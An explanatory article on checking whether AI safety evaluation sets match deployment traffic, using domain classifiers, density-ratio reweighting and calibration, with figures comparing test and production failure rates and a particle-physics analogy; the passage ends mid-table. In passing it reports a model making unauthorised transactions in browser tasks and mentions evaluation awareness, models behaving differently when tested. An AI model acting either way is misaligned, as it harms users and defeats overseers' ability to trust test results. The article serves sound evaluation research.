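# Using domain classifiers and density ratios to check whether AI evaluation sets match deployment

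## The problem: test inputs are chosen, deployment inputs arrive

Developers of language models test each new model before release on a fixed collection of inputs and count how often it does something it should not. That count covers only the test inputs, but the people who rely on it usually want to know how often the model will misbehave once the public is using it. One way to check whether the test result applies to public use is to compare the test inputs with real ones. An evaluator collects a sample of real inputs, mixes it with the test inputs and trains a small model, called a domain classifier, to tell which is which. If the classifier does no better than guessing, the test inputs resemble the real ones, at least in the features available to it. If it does better, its scores indicate which kinds of input the test contains too many or too few of. The evaluator can use those scores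 to re-estimate the failure rate for real use, or just report how much the two sets differ.

### Why the test rate and the rate in use come apart

Test inputs mostly come from people looking for failures. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the industry's pre-release tests as a mix of synthetic prompts, handwritten prompts and real prompts that testers picked for being difficult, severe or adversarial. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) notes that many safety evaluations need extreme, unrealistic contexts to make a model misbehave, and *Safe for Whom?* (2025) objects that most of them test isolated prompts, without a user or interface.

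Testers have good reason to search for failures, because failures can be rare. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI estimate that GPT-5.4, one of the company's ChatGPT models, produced disallowed violent content in 13.7 of every 100,000 replies in the live service. A tester who drew 1,000 conversations at random would most likely see no case of it and learn little. But when testers enrich a set with failures, its failure rate depends on how much they enriched it.

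OpenAI's figures indicate roughly how large the effect is. For its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with each model, the company runs a test set called Challenging Prompts, which it builds from real conversations that earlier models handled badly. Williams and colleagues compared those results with the rates they measured in production after release.

| Kind of disallowed content | Failures on Challenging Prompts, GPT-5.2 → GPT-5.4 | Failures per 100,000 production replies, GPT-5.2 → GPT-5.4 |
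|---|---|---|
| Violence | 9.1% → 16.9% | 11.4 → 13.7 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 2.1% → 2.9% | 24.9 → 15.9 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 7.7% → 0.0% | 13.2 → 11.4 |
| Sexual content | 3.9% → 6.7% | 88.7 → 110.2 |
| Extremism | 0.0% → 0.0% | 0.8 → 4.6 |

For GPT-5.4, the test rate is about 1,200 times the production rate for violence and about 60 times for sexual content, so no single factor converts test rates into production rates. The two rates can also move in opposite directions. For violent wrongdoing, the test rate rose while the production rate fell. Across three successive releases and nine categories, Challenging Prompts gave the right direction in 16 of 27 cases, and in only 7 of the 13 cases where the production rate had changed by a factor of 1.5 or more. The researchers also tried a separate conversion for each category, fitting a line between the logarithms of the two rates on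 three earlier models. The result was close for violence (12.1 predicted, 13.7 observed) but far too low for non-violent wrongdoing (0.7 predicted, 11.4 observed).

The choice of inputs may not account for the whole gap, because OpenAI also runs these tests without the safeguards that surround the model in the product, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). In the GPT-5.4 system card, OpenAI warned that it had made the tests deliberately difficult and that their error rates do not represent average traffic. The Astra card repeats the warning for tests covering teenage users, factual errors that users had flagged, and deception in coding tasks. Many of these prompts are real but unrepresentative because of how they were selected, so an evaluator cannot fix the problem just by taking test prompts from logs.

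### Describing the two sets

The *evaluation set* is the collection of inputs that testers run a model on before or outside real use, such as five hundred handwritten requests for phishing emails. Its density, $p_{\text{eval}}(x)$, is the relative frequency of an input $x$ in that set. The *deployment distribution* is the distribution of inputs the model receives in real use, with density $p_{\text{dep}}(x)$. For a coding assistant, it might consist largely of bug reports, half-finished functions and pasted error messages.

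A product can have several deployment distributions, so an evaluator has to specify which one they mean. Williams and colleagues left out business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files and all traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so their rates apply only to the remaining traffic. When OpenAI simulated Astra's behaviour on its own employees' coding sessions, it cautioned that internal and external use differ too much for the result to directly measure external safety.

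The *density ratio*,

$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{dep}}(x)}{p_{\text{eval}}(x)},$$

is how many times more common an input is in deployment than in the evaluation set. If requests to explain an error message make up 30% of coding traffic and 5% of the test, their ratio is 6. If attempts to trick the model out of its safety rules make up 0.1% of traffic and 40% of the test, theirs is 0.0025.

We can't calculate these ratios directly for free-text inputs because almost every prompt is unique. Instead, we can train a *domain classifier*, a model that predicts whether an input came from deployment (label 1) or from the evaluation set (label 0). With chat prompts, it might learn that "thanks, now make it shorter" is more likely to come from deployment and a neatly numbered list of harmful demands from the evaluation set. A short formula converts the classifier's probabilities into estimated density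 ratios.

The classifier works on a *feature representation*, a set of numbers that stands for the prompt. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), a study of language models that grade other models' answers, represents each question by weighted counts of its words and word pairs. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) uses an embedding, a list of numbers that another model computes from the text. *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026) estimates the ratio both on the original inputs and on a learned representation. The choice of representation matters because two prompts with identical features get identical ratios. A classifier that receives only the length of a message will give a long bug report and an equally long request for malware the same ratio.

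### A change in the inputs and a change in the behaviour

Suppose a chatbot fails on 10% of harmful requests and 0.01% of ordinary ones, and gets no other kind. On a test with equal numbers of each, it fails about 5% of the time. If only one in a thousand requests in deployment is harmful, the same model fails about 0.02% of the time, a rate about 250 times lower.

This is *covariate shift*: inputs differ in frequency between two settings, but the model's behaviour on a given input is the same in both. *CLIP-like Model as a Foundational Density Ratio Estimator* (2025) states the usual condition, which is that the distribution of outputs given inputs stays fixed while the distribution of inputs moves. In symbols, let $f_{\text{eval}}(x)$ be the chance that the model fails on input $x$ during the test, and $f_{\text{dep}}(x)$ the chance that it fails on the same input in use. The two overall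 failure rates are then

$$R_{\text{eval}} = \sum_x p_{\text{eval}}(x)\, f_{\text{eval}}(x), \qquad R_{\text{dep}} = \sum_x p_{\text{dep}}(x)\, f_{\text{dep}}(x).$$

Covariate shift means that $f_{\text{eval}} = f_{\text{dep}}$, so the whole gap comes from the $p$ terms. A domain classifier gives information only about the $p$ terms.

The $f$ terms can also change. DataEval's *Distribution Shift*, a documentation page for a data-checking software library, uses the term "concept drift" for cases where only the relation between inputs and correct outcomes changes, and notes that real shifts often combine several types. The Astra card has an example close to everyday use, in which OpenAI gave its models office tasks in a browser, with and without a written policy on when to stop and ask the user for approval. GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous flagship, made unauthorised transactions in 38.0% of cases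 without the policy and 7.4% with it. Users get the version with the policy by default, so an evaluator who ran the same tasks without it would have overestimated the failure rate about fivefold, despite matching the requests very well.

Whether a classifier can detect the policy depends on what $x$ includes. If $x$ is everything the model receives, it includes the policy text, so the policy is a difference in inputs and a classifier could in principle detect it. But evaluators often have only the user's message. If $x$ is that message, the same difference appears as changed behaviour, and the classifier cannot detect it. Behaviour may also change because of evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested.

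### Different, how different, and does it matter?

A comparison of inputs can answer three separate questions, and people easily take an answer to one for an answer to another.

The weakest question is whether the two sets differ at all. For language models they nearly always do, and a large enough sample will prove it. One of DataEval's detectors compares average errors between two batches of data. Its developers capped the effective sample size at 75 because, without the cap, the test found statistically significant differences that were too small to matter.

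A domain classifier gives a convenient scale for how much evaluation and deployment inputs differ. Its *AUC* is the chance that it scores a random deployment input above a random evaluation input. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. The AUC measures how easily the classifier separates the two sets with the features it has.

A safety team mostly needs to know whether the difference between the test and deployment sets changes the failure rate, and the AUC doesn't measure that. If the test prompts are tidy paragraphs and real users type in lower case with spelling mistakes, a classifier will separate the sets almost perfectly, yet the failure rate may be the same for both. Now suppose the sets match exactly, except that one deployment conversation in a thousand is of a kind the test lacks, and the model fails on every one of those. Even a perfect classifier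 reaches an AUC of only 0.5005, but those conversations add 100 failures per 100,000 conversations, about seven times GPT-5.4's whole production rate for violent content. Safety failures are rare enough that the second case is more worrying than the first.

DataEval notes that detectors working on input features can't tell whether a shift affects the model's predictions. *Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) addresses the harder question of whether an ordinary classifier's accuracy on a user's data has fallen below its accuracy on the test data by more than a margin fixed in advance. Its test uses signals from the model's own outputs, mainly its confidence. For models that label satellite images by land use, the test detected every accuracy drop of more than 3%. The paper also concedes that nobody can guarantee the confidence-based estimates stay accurate on the user's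 data without some assumption about how that data differs from the test data.

### What the check needs, and who has it

An evaluator needs a sample of deployment inputs, the evaluation inputs, and graded outcomes for the evaluation inputs only. Much of the method's appeal is that nobody has to grade the deployment sample. Pouget and colleagues use the same setup, in which the model's provider has a labelled test set and its user has an unlabelled, representative sample. They note that the user may have no labels because experts are scarce, or because outcomes are unobservable or arrive much later. An unreleased language model has no deployment outcomes to grade because it has not yet replied to anyone. Its deployment sample has to come from the users of an earlier model, so even a developer with complete logs can only forecast $p_{\text{dep}}$.

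Developers do hold those logs. Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four deployments between August 2025 and March 2026, all from users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. A company that runs a model for its own staff also has such logs. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) describes one company where 12% of internal requests came with tools the model could call. Its engineers found that existing benchmarks did not match this traffic. They built a tool-use test that matched it by subject, number of tools, stage of the dialogue and depth of the task.

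Researchers outside the labs have much less deployment data. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, observe that privacy usually prevents the labs from sharing real conversations with academics or safety organisations. The usual substitute is WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its users agreed to publication in exchange for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The conversations are old and mostly short. About two thirds of those in Sheahan and Carroll's sample had no more than two user messages. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, supplement 20 WildChat transcripts with 20 Claude Code sessions from research fellows. These 40 transcripts are enough for pairwise comparisons, but hardly enough to estimate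 how common each kind of request is.

WildChat predicts production failure rates better than its age suggests. When Williams and colleagues had new models answer its prompts, the resulting failure rates missed the production rates by a factor of 2.44 on average, against 1.75 when they used recent OpenAI traffic. But Sheahan and Carroll found errors about 37 times larger in the six categories closest to agentic work, where a model carries out long tasks with tools, than in the rest. An outsider who trains a domain classifier on WildChat gets the density ratio of WildChat to the evaluation set, and has to argue separately that WildChat resembles the deployment in question, which would be hard for a coding agent in 2026.

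Researchers disagree about what to do with such a sample once they have it. Some would weight each test result by its estimated density ratio, as *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* does for a related purpose. Others would only measure how easily the test can be distinguished from real use and try to make it harder to distinguish, as Ahlqvist and colleagues do by asking a model which of two transcripts looks more real. Williams and colleagues draw the test inputs from deployment itself, replaying real conversations with the new model. Some doubt that comparing inputs can establish whether a test matches deployment. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) support this view in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, arguing that the same model can answer the same question differently depending on the software,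 users and oversight around it.

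## The case for reweighting: how a classifier's output becomes a weight

Reweighting keeps the evaluation set and its grades and changes only how much each item counts. If a kind of request is six times as common in deployment as in the evaluation set, each evaluation item of that kind counts six times. If it is one-thirtieth as common, each item counts one-thirtieth as much. The weighted average then estimates the failure rate in deployment. Testers can therefore include many attacks in their sets and still report a failure rate for ordinary use.

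### From the classifier's odds to a density ratio

Suppose an evaluator pools $n_{\text{dep}}$ deployment inputs with $n_{\text{eval}}$ evaluation inputs and looks at all the inputs of one kind, $x$. About $n_{\text{dep}}\,p_{\text{dep}}(x)$ of them came from deployment and about $n_{\text{eval}}\,p_{\text{eval}}(x)$ from the evaluation set. By Bayes' rule, the probability that such an input came from deployment is

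$$c(x) = \frac{n_{\text{dep}}\,p_{\text{dep}}(x)}{n_{\text{dep}}\,p_{\text{dep}}(x) + n_{\text{eval}}\,p_{\text{eval}}(x)}.$$

The probability that it came from the evaluation set, $1 - c(x)$, has the same denominator. Dividing the first by the second removes the denominator, and rearranging gives

$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{dep}}(x)}{p_{\text{eval}}(x)} = \frac{c(x)}{1 - c(x)} \times \frac{n_{\text{eval}}}{n_{\text{dep}}}.$$

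The first factor is the odds that the input came from deployment. The second cancels the effect of the sample sizes, since collecting ten times as many deployment inputs multiplies those odds by ten for every input.

A domain classifier has to learn $c(x)$ from labelled examples, and its training objective determines whether it can. Developers usually train classifiers to minimise *log loss*, which charges $-\ln c$ for a deployment input and $-\ln(1-c)$ for an evaluation input. If a share $q$ of the inputs of kind $x$ came from deployment, the average charge for answering $c$ is

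$$L(c) = -q \ln c - (1-q)\ln(1-c).$$

The slope of this function is $-q/c + (1-q)/(1-c)$, which is zero only at $c = q$, so the average loss is lowest when the classifier outputs the true probability. When $q = 0.857$, an output of 0.857 gives an average loss of 0.41, and an output of 0.99 gives 0.67. Accuracy would not distinguish the two outputs, because both amount to guessing "deployment", which is right 85.7% of the time.

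Nobody has to know $p_{\text{dep}}$ or $p_{\text{eval}}$ separately. Under covariate shift the model fails on $x$ with the same probability $f(x)$ in both settings, so

$$R_{\text{dep}} = \sum_x p_{\text{dep}}(x)\,f(x) = \sum_x p_{\text{eval}}(x)\,w(x)\,f(x),$$

and the right-hand side is an average over evaluation items, each multiplied by its ratio. (This also needs overlap: every kind of input found in deployment must have some chance of appearing in the evaluation set.) This is fortunate, because a density for prompts would have to assign a probability to every possible message. A classifier can ignore whatever the two sets have in common, such as English grammar, and learn only the differences. *CLIP-like Model as a Foundational Density Ratio Estimator* gives a further reason to estimate the ratio directly, which is that errors in two separately estimated densities accumulate.

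Statisticians have discussed the link between classification and density ratios since at least 1989, when Silverman and Jones covered it in a commentary on 1951 work by Fix and Hodges. In 1998 Qin studied case-control data, where researchers sample patients and healthy people separately, and showed that fitting a logistic regression to the pooled sample amounts to modelling the ratio of the two groups' densities. Cheng and Chu used the same two-sample model in 2004 to estimate the densities themselves. Shimodaira proposed in 2000 that training data be weighted by the density ratio when the inputs are going to shift. In 2007 Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller applied such weights to the held-out errors in cross-validation, which is very close to reweighting an evaluation.

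### A worked example

An assistant might receive three kinds of request. Its evaluation set is mostly adversarial prompts, but its users mostly want everyday advice. The evaluator trains the classifier on equal numbers of evaluation and deployment inputs.

| Kind of request | Share of evaluation | Share of deployment | Classifier output | Weight | Failure rate | Adds to raw rate | Adds to reweighted rate |
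|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 60% | 2% | 0.032 | 0.033 | 20% | 12.0 points | 0.4 points |
| Coding | 30% | 38% | 0.559 | 1.27 | 5% | 1.5 points | 1.9 points |
| Everyday advice | 10% | 60% | 0.857 | 6 | 1% | 0.1 points | 0.6 points |
| Total | 100% | 100% | | | | 13.6% | 2.9% |

For adversarial prompts, the classifier's output is 2/(2 + 60) = 0.032. The odds are 0.032/0.968 = 0.033, which is the weight when the two samples are the same size. Reweighting lowers the failure rate from 13.6% to 2.9%.

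The weights also change which failures look most important. Adversarial prompts produce almost nine tenths of the failures in the evaluation, but only about one seventh of those expected in deployment, where coding requests account for two thirds. A team that wanted to reduce the number of failures its users meet would start with coding. (It might still put the attacks first if those failures do more harm, because the weights count failures and ignore how bad each one is.)

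If the evaluator had collected 10,000 deployment inputs and only 1,000 evaluation inputs, the classifier's outputs would have been 0.25, 0.927 and 0.984. Their odds are 0.33, 12.7 and 60, and multiplying these odds by 1,000/10,000 gives the weights in the table.

With three known categories, the evaluator could count the categories in both samples and divide, without needing a classifier. A classifier is useful when the relevant kinds of input are unknown, too numerous to count or a matter of degree, as they are for free text.

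In this example, reweighting the enriched evaluation set gives a less precise estimate than grading a random sample of deployment requests. With 1,000 items each, the standard error is about 0.8 percentage points for the reweighted estimate, even if every weight is exactly right, and 0.5 points for the random sample. The difference arises because only 100 of the evaluation items represent the most common kind of request, so each failure among them moves the reweighted estimate by 0.6 points.

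But suppose only adversarial prompts fail, so the failure rate in deployment is 0.4%. A random sample of 1,000 requests would contain about four failures and have a standard error of 0.2 points. The evaluation set would contain about 120 failures, and the reweighted estimate would have a standard error of roughly 0.04 points, given a deployment sample large enough to estimate the weights precisely. That sample can be large because it needs no grading. Reweighting therefore helps most when a failure is rare in use and concentrated in the kind of input that testers have collected on purpose.

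### Why calibration matters more than accuracy

A classifier is *calibrated* if its probabilities match frequencies. For example, about 80% of the inputs to which it gives a probability of 0.8 should really come from deployment. The weight formula uses the probability itself, so an error in the probability directly affects the estimate. Measuring accuracy may not reveal such an error, because accuracy depends only on whether the probability is above or below 0.5.

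The two versions below distort the classifier's outputs from the three-category example. The overconfident version doubles the log odds, and the underconfident version halves them.

| Classifier | Output for adversarial, coding, advice | Accuracy | Estimated failure rate in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 0.032, 0.559, 0.857 | 79% | 2.9% |
| Overconfident | 0.001, 0.616, 0.973 | 79% | 1.5% |
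| Underconfident | 0.154, 0.530, 0.710 | 79% | 6.0% |

All three classifiers make the same guesses and rank the inputs in the same order, so they score the same on any measure of accuracy or ranking. Yet one gives half the true failure rate and another gives double. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* proves, for the scores of language-model judges, that any strictly increasing transformation of a score leaves its ranking performance unchanged. A classifier can therefore rank inputs well and still give very bad probabilities.

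The weight becomes more sensitive to the classifier's probability as the classifier becomes more certain that an input comes from deployment. With equal samples, a probability of 0.50 gives a weight of 1 and a probability of 0.51 gives 1.04, but moving from 0.98 to 0.99 raises the weight from 49 to 99. *Beyond IPS* (2026), a study that uses logs from an old advertising policy to estimate how new ones would perform, similarly notes that a few weights become very large when the classifier is confident that the old policy did not produce an item.

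Even a perfectly calibrated classifier can give a poor estimate if its features don't separate inputs on which the model behaves differently. Suppose its only feature is whether a message contains code. It would correctly give coding requests a probability of 0.559 and all others 0.470. But adversarial prompts and everyday advice would share a weight of 0.89, and the estimated failure rate would be 12.6%, hardly better than the raw figure.

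Extra features can also do harm. A feature such as formatting may separate the two sets but have no effect on failures. Including it then makes the weights more extreme without improving the estimate. If a domain classifier is very accurate, an evaluator should therefore check which features it relies on.

### The procedure

In practice an evaluator might go through the following steps.

1. *Represent the inputs.* The evaluator converts every input from both sets into the same features, after removing differences that come only from storage, such as timestamps or file headers. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* uses an embedding of 384 numbers per question, on the grounds that nobody can reliably estimate density ratios on raw prompts.

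2. *Train the classifier on one part of the data.* The evaluator divides both sets into parts and trains on one part of each, using log loss. Logistic regression is a sensible start because it has few parameters to overfit. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *E-valuator*, used it to estimate density ratios from a few hundred examples. Their aim was to detect AI agents' runs that were heading for failure, so their success says something about the sample size but little about whole prompts, since their inputs were short sequences of scores.

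3. *Calibrate on a second part.* A common correction is Platt scaling, which fits a logistic curve from the classifier's scores to the true labels. Isotonic regression fits a rising step function instead, and needs more data. Either way, the evaluator should then check that the probabilities match frequencies on inputs that neither the training nor the correction used, above all near 1, where an error does the most damage.

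4. *Predict on the remaining evaluation items.* A flexible classifier can memorise its training items and recognise them as evaluation inputs, which pushes their weights towards zero. To avoid wasting data, the evaluator can rotate the parts, so that every evaluation item gets a score from a classifier that did not train on it. With very small samples this may be impractical. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* reports that its researchers did without such rotation because they had only 24 items to fit on per domain.

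5. *Compute the weights.* Each item's weight is its odds times $n_{\text{eval}}/n_{\text{dep}}$, where the counts are those of the classifier's training data. Software that balances the two classes automatically has already made this correction, and applying it twice would be a mistake.

6. *Average the graded failures.* Let $y_i$ be 1 if the model failed on item $i$ and 0 if it did not. The self-normalised estimate is

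$$\hat R_{\text{dep}} = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, y_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

7. *Bootstrap the interval.* The evaluator draws new samples of both sets from the originals, with replacement, and repeats steps 2 to 6 on each, perhaps a thousand times. The middle 95% of the resulting estimates is an approximate confidence interval. Repeating only step 6 would treat the weights as known and make the interval too narrow.

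Dividing by the sum of the weights in step 6 keeps the estimate between 0 and 1. It also cancels any constant that multiplies all the weights, including the sample-size factor. *Multi-Agent Conformal Prediction with Personalized Statistical Validity* (Vejling, Mazoyer and colleagues, 2026) can therefore use the odds without that factor as weights when it combines data from several organisations.

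The factor is still worth calculating because it allows a quick check. If the ratios are right, the weights average 1 over the evaluation set. An average of 0.6 would suggest that the classifier is badly calibrated, or that some deployment inputs have no counterpart among the evaluation items. *Simulation-Based Inference and Unbinned Asimov Construction with Hybrid Neural Density Estimation* (2026), a particle-physics paper, scales its ratios to average one and lists further checks. One of them, reweighting closure, is easy to apply to prompts. The evaluator applies the weights to the evaluation set and checks whether it now resembles deployment in features such as message length, language and topic. A mismatch shows that the weights are wrong, but a match is weaker evidence because it covers only the features compared.

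Very unequal sample sizes can bias the estimated ratios even after the correction factor is applied. *Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio* (2025) cites simulations by Awaya and colleagues in which classifier-based ratios were severely biased when the sample sizes differed or the two distributions overlapped poorly. An evaluator with a million logged conversations and 500 test prompts may do better to train the classifier on a subsample of the logs.

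The bootstrap can understate uncertainty when failures are rare. In the worked example, 100 advice items with a 1% failure rate will contain no failures about 37% of the time. The estimate then falls to around 2.3%. Since no resample can contain a failure that the original sample lacks, the interval includes no uncertainty about the failure rate on advice, which makes up 60% of real use. This is likely to be common in safety evaluations, so the evaluator should at least report the number of graded failures for each heavily weighted kind of input.

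### What happened when researchers tried it

The closest published match to this procedure is *Sampling Bias Compensation for Robust Evaluation of Audio Classification Systems* (Naranjo-Alcazar, Mesaros and colleagues, 2026), which considers a system that classifies recordings by where they were made, such as a bus or a park. A city-wide monitoring project collects far more audio than anyone can annotate, and the clips that annotators choose to label are usually not a random sample. Accuracy on the labelled clips may therefore differ from accuracy on the whole stream.

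To measure the effect, the researchers treated 1,620 fully labelled ten-second clips as the deployment data. They then pretended to have labels for only 50 to 1,550 of them, chosen by one of five rules. They trained a logistic regression to distinguish the labelled subset from the full collection, using 100 features per clip from inside the sound-recognition model, and turned its odds into weights. They also tried two other ratio estimators. One fitted a smooth density to each set, which was unstable until the researchers compressed the features to eight dimensions. The other compared each clip's distances to its nearest neighbours in the two sets. They repeated every setting 500 times.

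How well the weights worked depended on how the annotators chose the clips. When they picked clips as different from one another as possible, the unweighted accuracy was too low, and the logistic-regression weights brought it close to the true value with 300 labels or fewer. When they picked the most central clip from each cluster of similar ones, the same weights overshot and the two other estimators did well. When they picked the clips about which the model was least confident, no method corrected the bias. Naranjo-Alcazar and colleagues conclude that weighting makes the estimates substantially more reliable, which seems too generous given that last result. They also plot the errors without tabulating them, so the improvement is hard to quantify.

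The failure matters for safety because, of the five rules, picking uncertain clips is the most similar to choosing prompts for their difficulty. A small labelled set chosen this way contains few or none of the clips that are easy for the model, and weighting cannot restore missing items. The experiment also favoured the method because the labelled clips were part of the deployment collection, so the model was certain to behave the same way on them in testing and deployment. Evaluators cannot assume this of a language model, which may behave differently under test.

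*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* includes a cleaner test of whether estimated weights work when the conditions hold. Its language-model judges state how likely each answer is to be correct. The researchers wanted to learn a correction to these probabilities from graded answers in one setting and apply it in another. They built an artificial case from real grading records, in which the two settings had very different mixes of scores but the same relation between score and correctness. They measured the result with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome, where lower is better. The correction scored 0.324 without weights, 0.256 with estimated weights, and 0.257 with the true weights.

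Estimating the weights therefore did not measurably worsen the results. On 448 transfers between real tasks, such as from mathematics problems to summaries, weighting made no difference (0.362 with and without it), because the classifier could separate the questions almost perfectly, leaving little overlap to use. According to the paper, such a failure could mean that behaviour differs between the settings, that the sets don't overlap, that the classifier's ratios are wrong or that the sample is too small, and the failure alone isn't enough to tell which.

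*Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* also uses density ratios with language models, but to provide a guarantee about answers rather than to estimate a failure rate. Conformal prediction replaces a model's single answer with a set of answers that should contain the correct one at a chosen rate, here 90%. The standard method uses graded questions to find how low a probability the model tends to give the correct answer, sets a threshold accordingly, and includes every answer above it. When new questions come from another field, the sets often contain the correct answer less than 90% of the time. The paper's method, which follows 2019 work by Tibshirani and colleagues, weights the graded questions by their density ratio so that those resembling the new questions have more influence on the threshold.

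The researchers tested it on multiple-choice questions from 17 subjects, with six options each. For each of 16 openly available models, they set the threshold on one subject and tested on another, covering all 272 ordered pairs. With the standard method, several models fell short of 90% in more than half of the pairs. Weighting raised the median for every model and reduced the number of bad shortfalls, but made the answer sets moderately larger.

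Some of that gain may not come from better weights. Conformal prediction adds an imaginary question with an infinitely bad score as a safety margin, and the new method gives this question the largest weight found in the sample. The prediction sets therefore grow when the weights are uneven, even if the weights are poor. However, coverage rose most where the standard method had fallen furthest short and barely changed where it had already reached 90%. This counts in the new method's favour, because a uniform enlargement of the sets would not explain it well. A safety test would apply the same caution by reporting an upper limit on the failure rate that rises as the weights become less even.

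Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals*, come nearest to what a safety team would want to calculate, a language model's average score under a deployment distribution. They also address the cost of grading. Suppose that experts grade a random subset of the evaluation items and another language model cheaply scores all of them. Let $\bar Y_L$ be the weighted average of the expert grades, and $\bar S_L$ and $\bar S_T$ the weighted averages of the cheap scores on the expert-graded subset and on the whole set. The estimate is

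$$\bar Y_L - \beta\,(\bar S_L - \bar S_T).$$

If the automatic scores in the expert-graded subset are unusually high, the second term corrects for that. Both averages of automatic scores estimate the same quantity, so a biased automatic grader adds no systematic error in large samples. The coefficient $\beta$ affects only precision, and the researchers choose it to minimize the variance.

In experiments by Zhang and colleagues on eight benchmarks and three models, a related estimator had a mean squared error about 5.5 times smaller than one that used the expert grades alone. Those experiments estimated accuracy at each level of difficulty, school grade or length, without deployment weights. Zhang and colleagues present the deployment-weighted version only as theory, which assumes that the density ratio is bounded and already known, so its guarantees do not cover a ratio estimated with a classifier.

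### No published use on a safety evaluation

Searches of preprints posted since June 2025 found no study that uses a domain classifier to reweight a safety evaluation of a language model. An older paper or an internal company report may exist, but as of October 2026 the case for using the method in safety evaluations rests on the mathematics and on results from other fields.

Some safety researchers already extrapolate from tests to deployment without such weights. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) forecasts the number of incidents by multiplying a failure rate by the expected number of queries. The failure rate is calculated from 9,000 replies per model to 90 equally weighted prompts, which amounts to setting every density ratio to 1. In the three-category example, this method would forecast 136,000 failures per million requests,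 when the true figure is 29,000. The paper's comparisons between models may be less affected than its absolute numbers, provided that the models fail on the same kinds of prompt.

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) weights by category, multiplying the share of harmful requests in each category that a model does not refuse by how often that category occurs in WildChat. On the benchmarks, models refused sexual content about as often as violence and extremism, but the estimated real-world frequency of unrefused requests was about ten times higher for sexual content because users ask for it much more often.

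This is the counting version of the worked example, and it may be the best place to start for a safety team without a data scientist. Its weakness is that it assumes a benchmark's requests for violent content resemble those of users. Benchmark writers tend to choose blatant or cunning examples, whereas a typical user may be writing a thriller. A domain classifier could in principle detect such differences within a category and reduce the weight of prompts nobody sends in practice.

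Density-ratio weights correct for which inputs are in an evaluation set, but not for which replies someone chose to grade. If human graders looked only at replies that an automatic filter had flagged, their grades would be *selective labels*, outcomes that researchers observe for only some cases. The same problem arises in medicine when researchers have results only for patients whom a doctor decided to test. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) combines reweighting for a changed population with a correction for selective labels. On partly simulated intensive-care data, the combined method tracked the true error in the new population more closely than methods that handled only one of the two problems. The paper mentions language-model evaluation as a future application.

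A large developer could run the missing test with data it already has. OpenAI has a large sample of real conversations, graded results on Challenging Prompts, and production failure rates to compare with a reweighted estimate. Williams and colleagues instead predicted those rates by sampling real traffic uniformly, which needs no weights. Reweighting might have worked poorly on Challenging Prompts, because OpenAI chose those prompts after earlier models had handled them badly. If the classifier can't distinguish a prompt that caused a failure from similar requests that didn't, and the testers kept only the failure, the model will probably fail more often on that prompt than on the similar requests in real traffic. The reweighted rate would then stay too high, even with a perfectly calibrated classifier.

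## Control region and signal region: using a ratio where it cannot be checked

Reweighting needs a sample of deployment inputs, and that sample may lack the inputs an evaluator worries about most. A company might have millions of logged chats but no record of its model moving money between real bank accounts, because it has not yet released the version that can. It could learn the density ratio on the inputs it has and assume that the ratio also holds for the rest. Particle physicists have long relied on this kind of assumption. They can observe and compare both samples in one part of the data, the *control region*, but have to infer one of the two distributions in the part they care about, the *signal region*.

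### The search for pairs of Higgs bosons

At the Large Hadron Collider, physicists smash protons together and record the particles that come out of each collision, or *event*. They are looking for events that produce two Higgs bosons, because the rate of such events depends on how strongly the Higgs field interacts with itself. Theory predicts that these events are about a thousand times rarer than events with a single Higgs boson, and nobody has yet observed one for certain. *Improved results on Higgs boson pair production in the 4b final state* (2026), by the CMS Collaboration, which runs one of the collider's detectors, rules out only rates above 4.7 times the predicted rate.

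A Higgs boson most often decays into two bottom quarks, so a pair of Higgs bosons often produces four. Each quark produces a spray of particles called a jet, and software tags the jets that probably came from a bottom quark. A *four-tag event* has four tagged jets and might come from a Higgs pair, but other processes, called the *background*, produce far more of these events. To tell whether the data contain any Higgs pairs, physicists have to know how many four-tag events the background alone would produce. They can't simulate the background accurately enough, so they have to estimate it from real data that may contain some Higgs pairs.

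*Background Modeling for Double Higgs Boson Production* (Manole, Bryant and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual solution and tests it on simulated collisions. The solution uses *three-tag events*, in which exactly three of the four jets are tagged. Very few of these events come from Higgs pairs. By the paper's estimate, about 80% of three-tag events contain two bottom quarks and two light ones, so the software must have mistaken a light quark for a bottom quark. Even so, their jets have energies and angles similar to those of the four-tag background, and three-tag events are several times more common.

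The physicists then divide both samples by mass. An algorithm groups the four jets into two pairs, one for each supposed Higgs boson, and calculates the masses $m_1$ and $m_2$ of the pairs. A real Higgs boson has a mass $m_H$ of about 125 GeV (the unit physicists use for particle masses). The signal region contains the events for which both masses are close to it,

$$\sqrt{\left(1-\frac{m_H}{m_1}\right)^2+\left(1-\frac{m_H}{m_2}\right)^2}\le\kappa,$$

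where $\kappa$ is a constant that sets the size of the region. The control region is a ring around it, where the masses are wrong for a Higgs pair but not far off. This gives four cells. In the simulation they contained the following numbers of events.

| | Control region | Signal region |
|---|---|---|
| Three-tag events | 159,427 | 201,568 |
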